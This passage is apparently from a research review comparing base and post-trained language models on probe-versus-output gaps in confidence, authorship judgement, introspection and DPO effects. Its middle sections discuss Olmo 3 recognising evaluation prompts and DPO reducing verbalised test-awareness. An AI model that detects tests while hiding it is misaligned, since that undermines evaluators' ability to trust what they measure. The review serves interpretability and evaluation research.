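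The weights of the two regressions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be too, so the regressions were about as similar as expected by chance. Because the weights could be unrelated even if the wider patterns behind them were related, Miao and Ungar also found ten directions that predicted each property and compared the two sets. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets.

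Miao and Ungar got a less extreme result when they calculated each direction as a difference of means, between high and low confidence and between high and low accuracy. The two directions had a cosine similarity of +0.26 at layer 21. Regression weights and the difference of means can give different directions, as they did in the steering comparisons. The base model's stated confidence was therefore poorly connected with its accuracy, but probably not unconnected.

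A third prompt asked for a confidence score and a worked solution together. With this prompt, the cosine similarity between the two mean-difference directions was negative, falling as low as −0.63 at layer 15 (−1 would mean opposite directions). Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes its effort on hard problems for a sign that it will succeed. But the prompt asked for the score before the working, and they describe taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for a solution may have caused the reversal on its own. The extremes of +0.26 and −0.63 also come from different layers, so they don't measure a change within any one layer.

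### Steering tuned models with base-model vectors

Miao and Ungar then tested whether the direction for stated confidence survives tuning. They put each question to the base model with 11 notes that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%. They averaged these differences over questions to get the steering vector. Because each difference comes from a single question, the vector should not reflect how hard the questions were.

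They added the base models' vectors to the tuned models' hidden states. The table gives the average confidence the tuned models stated, in percent.

| Tuned model | Steered down (−0.75) | No steering | Steered up (+0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

The vectors clearly still affect the tuned models, but it is less clear how much of the original mechanism survives, because the table has no results for a random direction or for the tuned models' own vectors. A vector three quarters as long as the average hidden state is a large intervention, and a random vector of that size might also disturb a model that normally states 88%.

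Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models are overconfident because they still have a confidence signal but fail to read it out. The transfer experiment supports only part of this claim, since it concerns the direction that controls what the model states. The claim also requires the tuned model to represent its accuracy, but the accuracy regressions Miao and Ungar plot come from a base model. To test this, researchers would need to fit the same regression to the tuned model and compare the results.

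The study's repair method is a better test of what the accuracy signal is worth. For each question, the regression first predicts how often the model will be right. The method then steers the model by the amount that should make it state that number. Miao and Ungar measured the result by expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. (They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give between 3.4 and 10.6.)

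Most of the gain from steering could come from training the regression on labelled questions and adjusting its predictions on further labelled data, since the steered model then outputs the regression's estimate. A fair comparison would apply the same adjustment to the confidence the model states without steering. Llama's unsteered confidence averaged 48.5% on a set of exam questions in one of the study's experiments and 18.7% on the same questions in another, so some of a base model's apparent calibration may depend on how researchers ask for its confidence.

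### Whether base models are better calibrated

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ran a broader comparison of 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They compared these ratings with how often the model was right and with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

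| Average over models | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Distance between stated confidence and answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The base models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the tuned models', and the difference was far too large to be chance. The tuned models' ratings correlated slightly more closely with their answer probabilities, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A model's stated confidence can also be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 60 of 100 questions and states 60% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero.

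Zhang and colleagues found that tuned models tend to give both high ratings and answer probabilities near 1. When nearly every score is high, neither measure can distinguish one answer from another. In regressions that accounted for the average and spread of the scores, whether a model was tuned mattered much less. Tuning could still be a cause, because it may have pushed the scores together, and accounting for the spread would then remove part of its effect.

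The base models also received two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models received format instructions in a system prompt. When Zhang and colleagues made the example scores identical, the models' own ratings clustered together, and when they made the scores very high, the ratings rose. The examples could therefore have improved the base models' calibration by showing them a moderate range of scores. Both measures in this study are outputs, so they don't show whether the tuned models' hidden states held better information about their accuracy.

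The mechanism behind the change in confidence is also unknown. Du and colleagues checked entropy neurons, which make a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which token is most likely. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so these neurons don't explain the change.

### When tuning lowers both scores

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tests probes and outputs on the same items in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Its 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, test whether a model can identify who is meant to do something. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is meant to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is, even though Mary's name is closer to "leave". The output score is the average over two ways of asking the question, and guessing gives 0.5.

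| Model | Output, base to tuned | Probe, base to tuned | Gap, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.594 to 0.510 | 0.938 to 0.833 | 0.344 to 0.323 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.708 to 0.771 | 0.986 to 0.958 | 0.278 to 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.573 to 0.510 | 0.812 to 0.625 | 0.240 to 0.115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.708 to 0.708 | 0.958 to 0.750 | 0.250 to 0.042 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 to 0.469 | 0.604 to 0.667 | 0.042 to 0.198 |

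The gap narrowed after instruction tuning in four pairs and widened in one. In Llama-3.2-3B, it nearly vanished because the probe got worse and the answers didn't change. Only Qwen3-1.7B gave better answers after tuning. In Gemma-4, the gap widened because the probe improved and the answers got worse, but the base model's probe averaged only 0.569 over three training runs, so there was little reliable information to compare.

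Lu and colleagues emphasise that tuning hurt Qwen3-0.6B's output more than its representation. The output's accuracy fell more in relative terms (14.1%, compared with 11.2% for the probe), but the probe's fell more in absolute terms (0.105, compared with 0.084), so the gap narrowed. These differences come from small numbers of items. The probe went from 45 right out of 48 to 40, and the output went from 57 right out of 96 answers to 49, so the change in the gap is equivalent to a single sentence.

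The results by sentence type suggest that tuning replaced a bias towards the first person named with a bias towards the second, which may be another explanation for the output's loss of accuracy. When asked directly who would leave, the base model chose the first person in 32 of the 48 sentences, and the tuned model in only 16. The first person was the right answer in half of the sentences, but neither model's choice depended much on whether that was the case. The tuned model's bias produced the largest gap in the study, on sentences like the one with "promised", where the model was right 25% of the time and the probe 90%.

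Lu and colleagues also ran two versions of the question that listed both names and averaged over the order of the options. Between the base and tuned models, accuracy fell from 0.531 to 0.500 in one version and rose from 0.552 to 0.562 in the other. Most of the drop in output accuracy disappears in these versions, so it depends on how the question is asked.

The probe scores need similar caution. Lu and colleagues reported each model's best result over all layers and several combinations of tokens, which inflates the scores. A probe can also learn that "promised" goes with the first name without detecting anything about the rest of the sentence. When they kept all sentences with a given verb out of the probe's training data, the probe still performed well in Qwen3-14B but not on the "promised" type in the smaller models tested. Part of the drop in Qwen3-0.6B's probe score after tuning may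 therefore reflect a loss of information about individual verbs.

To find where the network uses the information to produce its answer, Lu and colleagues copied hidden states from one sentence's run into another's. They measured how often this corrected the answer, compared with copying from a run with the wrong answer. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, copying worked best at layers 18 to 20, and the probe at layer 18. In the tuned version, copying worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. The tuned Qwen3-14B showed a similar gap, but they did not test its base version. Tuning may therefore make the network turn the information into an answer at a later layer, but one matched pair of models and 48 sentences are too little evidence to establish this. Steering along the probe's direction had no effect at any strength in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, but they tested the full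 range of strengths only on that model, so we can't compare steering before and after tuning.

### When tuning connects a representation to the output

Tuning can also make a model use something that its base version represented but did not use. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested models on 100 moral dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each event and measured how the wording changed the difference between a model's logits for "Yes" and "No".

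| Gemma 3 4B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for sympathetic or condemning wording | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| Average change in the verdict, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine similarity between the wording and verdict directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe distinguished the two kinds of account almost equally well in both models. The wording had no measurable effect on the base model's verdict but a large effect on the tuned model's. In the tuned model, the direction that separates the accounts also points partly towards "Yes" and away from "No".

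Interventions on the tuned model support a causal link. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average over all the dilemmas reduced the effect of the wording from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads left the effect almost unchanged. The direction for the wording was also aligned with other pairs of evaluative words, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but hardly at all with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog".

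The gap closed here, but that isn't obviously an improvement, because both accounts describe the same event and a consistent judge would give them the same verdict. A gap is a fault only if the property should affect the answer. For example, a model's doubt about a fact should affect what it says, but an author's tone often shouldn't.

A simpler explanation for the base model's result is that the model may not have treated the prompt as a question, so it had no verdict for the wording to change. Adding worked examples to the prompt could test this. The probe may also have relied on emotional vocabulary, since it was at least 85% accurate at every layer, including the earliest. Konrad and colleagues found similar effects of wording across ten tuned models from three families, but they compared only Gemma 3 4B with its base version.

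### What a pair of models can't separate

A matched pair differs only in instruction tuning, as Konrad and colleagues argue, but instruction tuning combines several changes. It adds new data, teaches the model a chat format and usually trains it on several objectives in turn. Comparing the two models measures only the combined effect of these changes. If stated confidence rises after tuning, for example, the cause could be confident example answers in supervised fine-tuning, raters who preferred confident answers, or the format of the confidence question.

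Some of that effect may not be specific to instruction tuning. Any further training changes the hidden states, so a frozen probe would probably lose some accuracy even if the developer had only continued pretraining on more text. A base model with that extra pretraining would be a useful control, but developers rarely publish one alongside an instruction-tuned model.

Comparing only the base and final models can also hide opposing effects from different stages of tuning. If supervised fine-tuning narrows a gap by 0.10 and preference tuning widens it by 0.10, the gap will be the same in both models and tuning will seem to have done nothing. The comparison also can't show at which stage a change happened. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that the moral representations it studied already existed in base models and changed during supervised fine-tuning,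 but not during preference tuning. Someone who had only the base models and the finished assistants could have attributed that change to preference tuning.

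## Following the gap through the stages of post-training

The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate checkpoints, saved between the base model and the finished assistant, for its OLMo models and for Tülu 3, a family it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Researchers can therefore repeat the same test after each stage of post-training.

### What published checkpoints make possible

If G is the gap at a given checkpoint, the total change splits into one term for each stage:

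G_final − G_base = (G_SFT − G_base) + (G_DPO − G_SFT) + (G_final − G_DPO).

Opposing changes that cancel in the total appear as separate terms.

Some model families also branch during post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes three lines trained from the Olmo 3 7B base model. The Think line goes through SFT on written-out reasoning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and adds its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the developers started from that checkpoint because it improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so it shows the effect of reinforcement learning without prior SFT or DPO.

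Public training recipes allow still finer tests. In *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the cbai-eval-awareness project reran the first 100 steps of the 32B Think model's SFT and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the developers' own scripts. Researchers could use the same scripts to change one stage and keep the others fixed.

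Without such a rerun, a comparison of stages is observational. Each stage changes the data, the objective and usually the amount of data. The Instruct line's own SFT stage uses about 2.2 million examples, while its DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs. Each stage also trains the model produced by the previous one. If SFT has already raised accuracy to 95%, DPO can add at most five points, even if it would have produced the same rise from the base model. Researchers may therefore credit SFT with effects that any assistant training would have, such as teaching the model to treat a prompt as a question. Separating the effect of the objective from the effect of its place in the sequence requires controlled training, such as the DPO conditions tested in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

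### Whether Olmo 3 recognises a test

Heidari and colleagues studied the Base, SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B. They used a probe to measure whether a model represents that it is being tested, a judge to check whether it says so, and steering to check whether the probe's direction affects what it says.

They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, taken at the last token. They computed a new direction for each checkpoint and tested it on 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They repeated the test with ten different samples.

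The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. The AUROC rose with SFT and then stayed about level. The direction also changed during SFT and then stayed nearly the same. The SFT, DPO and Think directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 with the base direction at 7B and 0.83 at 32B.

Benchmark prompts and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length. Building the direction from matched pairs makes it less likely to reflect those differences, but it still could. At several layers of the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that real conversations tended to score as more test-like than benchmark prompts.

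To measure what the models say, Heidari and colleagues drew three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. In one prompt, the model plays a supermarket manager who has to blame a closure on the safety of the area, when the real reason is money. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 1 meant a weak or ambiguous hint, such as "The user might be testing consistency here," while scores of 2 and 3 required a clear statement. The researchers also scored the replies from 0 to 100 using a looser prompt without that instruction. The table gives the percentage of replies in each group.

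| Stage | 7B: any hint | 7B: clear statement | 7B: looser judge above 0 | 32B: any hint | 32B: clear statement | 32B: looser judge above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14.9 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 0.2 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 63.9 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 0.2 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 56.7 |
| Think | 3.2 | 0.2 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 59.8 |

The rise at SFT consists entirely of weak hints. Clear statements fell from about 10 to 5 of the 3,000 replies at 7B and from about 16 to 2 at 32B. The format may explain part of the rise in hints. The post-trained checkpoints wrote out their reasoning and the base models did not, so the post-trained replies had more room for speculation about the user's motives.

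The looser judge's much higher figures are probably wrong. Heidari and colleagues read 80 replies that the looser judge had given at least 75 points and the stricter judge had given zero. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the others discussed the assigned role or the instructions. The stricter judge is more believable, but the team did not check it against human raters.

As in the medical triage study, subtracting a percentage of replies from an AUROC would not give a meaningful gap. The prompts also did not include a question about whether the model was being tested. A model that recognises a test and answers the question without mentioning it has made no error, unlike a model that gives a wrong answer about the Volvo bus.

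### How rare statements limit the correlation

If the output draws on what the probe detects, the prompts that the probe scores as most test-like should produce the most hints. Heidari and colleagues found little sign of this at any stage. In the 7B model, the strongest rank correlation at any layer was at most 0.05 at Base and about 0.16 at Think, where a random direction reached 0.12.

But these correlations could not have been high. Suppose a share p of the replies contain a hint, and a perfect probe ranks exactly those replies above all the others. If every reply counts simply as a hint or no hint, the rank correlation is

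ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p)).

At Base, p is 0.005, so even a perfect probe would score only 0.12. That is no higher than the random direction's score in the Think model, so the test at Base could hardly have detected a connection. At Think, p is 0.032 and the maximum score rises to 0.31. The observed score rises from 0.05 at Base to 0.16 at Think, but as a share of the maximum it rises only from about 40% to about half. Much of the apparent strengthening could therefore come from the hints becoming more common.

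A better test would be to ask the model directly whether it is being tested, using equal numbers of test and ordinary prompts. The answers would then vary enough for a strong correlation to appear, and researchers could score them on the same scale as the probe.

### Steering at each stage

Steering towards the test-like side of the direction made the models mention testing more often. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew at every stage and reached about 0.7 points on the 0–3 scale at Think. In the 32B model, the largest effect was highest at Base, fell after SFT, hardly changed at DPO and partly recovered to about 0.2 points at Think. The paper's abstract says that steering effects grow at every successive stage, but that is true only of the 7B model.

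Even the growth at 7B should be read with some caution. Heidari and colleagues list steering strengths of up to 2.4 for the 7B Think model but only up to 1.0 for the earlier checkpoints. If they compared the largest effects directly, this difference could exaggerate the last step. Even 1.0 is a strong intervention, and they report random-direction controls for the probe and the correlations but not for steering.

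### Two opposite effects of supervised fine-tuning

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran their name-matching task on all four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Out of 400 prompts, the base model got 194 wrong, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final model 48. The drop of nine errors at DPO is about what sampling error alone could produce. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. If both scores cover the same prompts, the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 at SFT, because the answers improved more than the probe did. The rank correlation between the model's and the probe's orderings of the candidate words also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667.

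Ravulapalli and Chadha describe these as observational comparisons that don't isolate the effect of any training objective. They also say the results don't show which stage formed the representation, and a probe could already find the right word for most prompts in the base model. They copied the original summary from a measurement log and have not yet published the raw results behind it.

Truth also becomes easier to decode during post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on the Base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo-3 at 7B and 32B. Post-training lowered the probes' error for every number of labelled examples tested. Much of the improvement had already happened during pretraining. With a million labelled examples, the probe error for the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 pretraining steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

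SFT can also make the answers worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He measured how well the difference between the logarithms of the two answer probabilities separated the texts, using

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a negative value means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

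On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B scored −0.12 as a base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 at the end of post-training. Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed near zero. But probes separated the summaries almost perfectly. In most layers, a probe trained on the base model's hidden states for the text worked almost as well on the final model. The gap therefore widened at SFT mainly because the answers got worse.

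The Olmo 3 results show why the order of training matters. On newspaper articles, the base model scored 0.60, the Think line's SFT checkpoint 0.08 and the Instruct line's SFT checkpoint −0.28. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so its fall of 0.88 happened over two rounds of SFT, with 0.52 in the first and 0.36 in the second. Someone who compared only the base model with the Instruct SFT model would attribute the whole fall to the Instruct data.

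This gap is less familiar than one about facts. Classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes, so the probes may have relied on ordinary differences in style. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The d′ scores therefore often reflect a shift in preference too small to change the answer a user would see.

SFT had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," where it narrowed the gap. Probes detected whether these statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models used that information poorly in their answers. Post-training fixed the answers, and Laubrock traced the improvement to SFT by comparing the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the same two models in which SFT had widened the other gap.

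### Locating the change between two checkpoints

Neighbouring checkpoints have the same architecture and closely related weights, so researchers can join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Laubrock did this with the base and SFT versions of Apertus on the textbook summaries. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ was 0.59, at least as high as the base model's. With the first 8 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference between the two models, which is evidence against the idea that SFT changed only the final step from hidden state to answer.

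The second hybrid did much worse than the SFT model, which scored −0.04, so joining the layers itself had an effect. On a factual judgement that SFT had hardly changed, the hybrids performed about as well as the original models. Laubrock notes that this is an imperfect control, because answers close to chance are easier to disturb.

He also copied hidden states from one checkpoint into the other at selected tokens. At layer 16, copying the states of the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints, while copying the states of the text itself changed almost nothing. The base model's question and cue states raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41, and the SFT model's lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. So by the middle of the network, SFT had mostly changed what the model takes from the text when it processes the question. In lower layers,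 the states of the text also contributed to the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

### Changes at the preference stage

OLMo-2-7B's name matching and Olmo 3 7B's recognition of tests changed most during SFT, and most of the changes in judging authorship also happened then. The clearest exception in Laubrock's results is the Olmo 3 Instruct line on short chat messages, where d′ fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO. That drop of 0.21 is small, given that moving the question before the text changed the measured effect of post-training by an average of 0.30 across models and types of text.

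Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) offer a stronger candidate in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They tested checkpoints of the 32B Think line on 444 prompts from safety benchmarks, such as harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A language model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Such remarks were common during SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about 1.5 times on average.

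The fall at DPO may reflect a gap opening at the preference stage, with the model still recognising a test but saying so less often. Heidari and colleagues' finding that the probe direction was nearly unchanged after SFT fits this interpretation, but the two results come from different prompts. On the MASK prompts, hints from the 32B model rose slightly at DPO, from 3.4% to 3.8%. Establishing that a gap opened would require running the probe on the safety prompts at both checkpoints.

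The training data explain the rise at SFT better than the fall at DPO. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both datasets. The reasoning mentioned testing in 21% of the SFT responses, 8% of the responses that DPO preferred and 1.6% of those it rejected. They suggest that DPO reduced such remarks because they are rarer in its preferred responses than in the SFT responses. But DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. If remarks occurred independently in the two responses, 7.9% of pairs (0.08 × 0.984) would have a remark only in the preferred response, and 1.5% (0.016 × 0.92) only in the rejected one. About five times as many pairs would then push the model towards mentioning a test as away from it. Something else about the preferred responses must have outweighed this, such as a style of reasoning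 in which the subject comes up less often.

The evidence about reinforcement learning is easier to interpret. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a comparison of OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think by the UK AI Security Institute and Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to the model cards, the two models had the same training data at every stage, but the newer one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Remarks about being tested were roughly twice as common in the newer model's output. Because only the length of one stage changed, this comparison is closer to an experiment than any between SFT and DPO, though it still measures only the output.

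The stage with the largest effect can also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model chooses between, when OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The branching factor measures variety, and a story has no correct answer for a model to represent, but the difference shows why we shouldn't assume the 7B results hold for larger models.

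DPO also reduced a difference between internal states in Tülu 3 at both model sizes tested. In that experiment, the model copies a sentence while instructed either to think about an unrelated word or not to think about it. Researchers measure how closely its hidden states match the direction for that word under each instruction and subtract one result from the other. This difference is not a representation-output gap, because it compares two sets of hidden states while the requested output stays the same. A smaller difference could mean that the instruction has less influence on the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers express more or less of what it represents.

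One reason the probe direction hardly moves after SFT may be that the later stages change the weights very little. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.09% for an Olmo 3 DPO stage and 0.08% for a reinforcement learning stage. Small changes can still have large effects on the output, as the sharp fall in remarks about testing at DPO suggests.

These models provide limited evidence about preference tuning in general because of the kind of preference data they were trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes a method called Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. In the data that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs could leave the gap unchanged even if training on the choices of raters who like confident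 or agreeable answers would widen it.

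## Experiments that apply preference tuning under controlled conditions

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers have to tune models themselves rather than rely on published checkpoints. They need several runs that start from the same weights and differ in one feature.

### What DPO optimises

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is

L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))]),

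where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a positive constant.

The formula comes from a more general aim, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. Written out, the aim is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β D(π‖π_ref),

where D is the same measure of distance between distributions that appears in the pretraining loss. The best possible model under this aim is

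π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A small β lets the reward change the probabilities a lot.

Suppose a reference model hedges 60% of the time and asserts an answer the other 40%. Asserting earns a reward 1 higher than hedging, and β is 0.5. The weight for asserting is 0.4 × e² = 2.96 and the weight for hedging stays at 0.60, so the tuned model asserts 2.96/3.56 = 83% of the time. DPO assumes that raters prefer one answer to another with probability σ(r₊ − r₋), so a reward advantage of 1 means they choose the assertion 73% of the time. With β = 2, the same preference would raise asserting only to 52%. If raters always chose the assertion, the loss would keep falling as the share of assertions approached 100%, so the model would keep shifting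 toward assertion until training ended.

These formulas do not include hidden states. Suppose a model's hidden states distinguish familiar questions from doubtful ones, and the model asserts an answer to 90% of the familiar questions and 40% of the doubtful ones. If raters cannot check the answers, they may prefer assertions equally in both cases. If tuning then adds 2 to the log-odds of asserting an answer on every question, the model will assert answers to 98.5% of the familiar questions and 83% of the doubtful ones. The output layer, or one of the last layers, could make this change by adding a constant. A probe on an earlier layer would score the same as before, but a user would learn much less from whether the model hedged.

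If the raters can check the answers, and they reward asserting by 1 on familiar questions and penalise it by 1 on doubtful ones, the model still asserts on 98.5% of the familiar questions but on only 8% of the doubtful ones. DPO can therefore widen or narrow a gap with the same loss and β, depending on whether the preferred answers match what the model represents.

The size of the gap again depends on how outputs are measured. When the raters could not check the answers, tuning shifted the log-odds by the same amount for every question, so the log-odds still separated familiar from doubtful questions as well as before. The gap would therefore appear wider in a study that scored sampled answers but unchanged in one that ranked questions by their log-odds.

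### Designing the comparison

All runs should start from one checkpoint, because earlier training changes the effect of later training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Training knowledge refusals before safety refusals preserved the models' general ability, but the reverse order substantially reduced both that ability and the share of factual questions they answered correctly.

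The runs, or arms, then differ in what they do with the preference data.

| Arm | Training | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The real pairs | The combined effect |
| Sham | The same pairs, with the preferred answer chosen at random | Whether the direction of the preference matters |
| Imitation | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | Whether the contrast with rejected answers matters |
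| Reversed | The same pairs, with every preference swapped | Whether the effect changes sign |
| Unrelated preference | Pairs that differ in something neutral, such as layout | Whether any consistent preference would have the same effect |

Researchers should measure the probe and the output on the same items before and after training in every arm. The effect of the preference on the gap is the gap's change in the preference arm minus its change in the sham arm.

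A sham arm with random labels matches the preference arm in the number of updates, but probably not in how far the model moves, which weakens it as a control. Each answer wins about half of its comparisons, so the ideal result is to stay at the reference model. A probe that is stable in both arms is still informative. If the probe changes only in the preference arm, the cause could be the preference or the larger movement, and the arm with an unrelated preference would help to tell which.

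Researchers who claim that tuning left the representation unchanged should also decide in advance the largest difference that counts as no change. Otherwise, if a small test set fails to detect a real loss, they could mistake that for stability.

### Reporting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested preference tuning on a task in which the experimenters inserted an internal state into the model themselves, as a vector representing a word. For "bread", for example, they took the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 unrelated words. They told the model that they would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies.

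A model that always answers yes would have a perfect detection rate, so the researchers subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one (around 40%). Among the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, the base and SFT models also gave many false alarms, and the DPO checkpoint was the earliest with almost none.

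To isolate DPO's contribution, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint under different conditions. Each condition used a single pass over the same 5,000 pairs from the OLMo developers' preference data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives the score in percentage points and the percentage of injections that the model both detected and named.

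| Condition | Detection minus false alarms | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| Another contrastive loss, with a penalty for leaving the reference | +14.3 | 6.8 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 | 2.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| SFT checkpoint, no further training | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |
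| SFT on the preferred answers, with the same kind of penalty | −15.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0 |

The model trained only to imitate the preferred answers used in DPO did no better than the checkpoint it started from, so improvement required contrasting those answers with the rejected ones. The reference model contributed little, since removing it worsened the result by only 1.6 points.

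Standard DPO raised the score by 25.9 points from the SFT checkpoint, but DPO with shuffled preferences (the sham arm) raised it by 12.1. Almost half of the gain therefore came without any consistent preference, and the direction of the preference accounts for the remaining 13.8 points. The sham result could be explained by the model making fewer claims of either kind, which would move its score from −11.5 towards zero.

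A score below zero means the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, and strong injections can make replies incoherent, so negative scores may partly reflect the scoring method.

Even after standard DPO, the model detected and named only 7% of the injected concepts (last column). The rate was 4.6% in the imitation arm and 3.5% for the developers' official DPO checkpoint. DPO mainly taught the model not to claim an injection when there was none.

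The result is also sensitive to β. On the OLMo SFT checkpoint, the score was +5.8 at β = 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5, so a researcher who tested only 0.5 could have concluded that DPO has no effect. On the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the score was −4.9 at β = 0.1 and +4.6 at 0.005, the best value tested, which is still far below the +38.2 of Google's finished assistant.

The subject of the pairs mattered less. Removing any one subject from the data, such as mathematics or safety, still gave scores between +8.3 and +14.2. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, as much as the whole set. Preference data chosen without regard to injected concepts therefore taught the model to report them more accurately. The researchers say they did not find the mechanism behind this.

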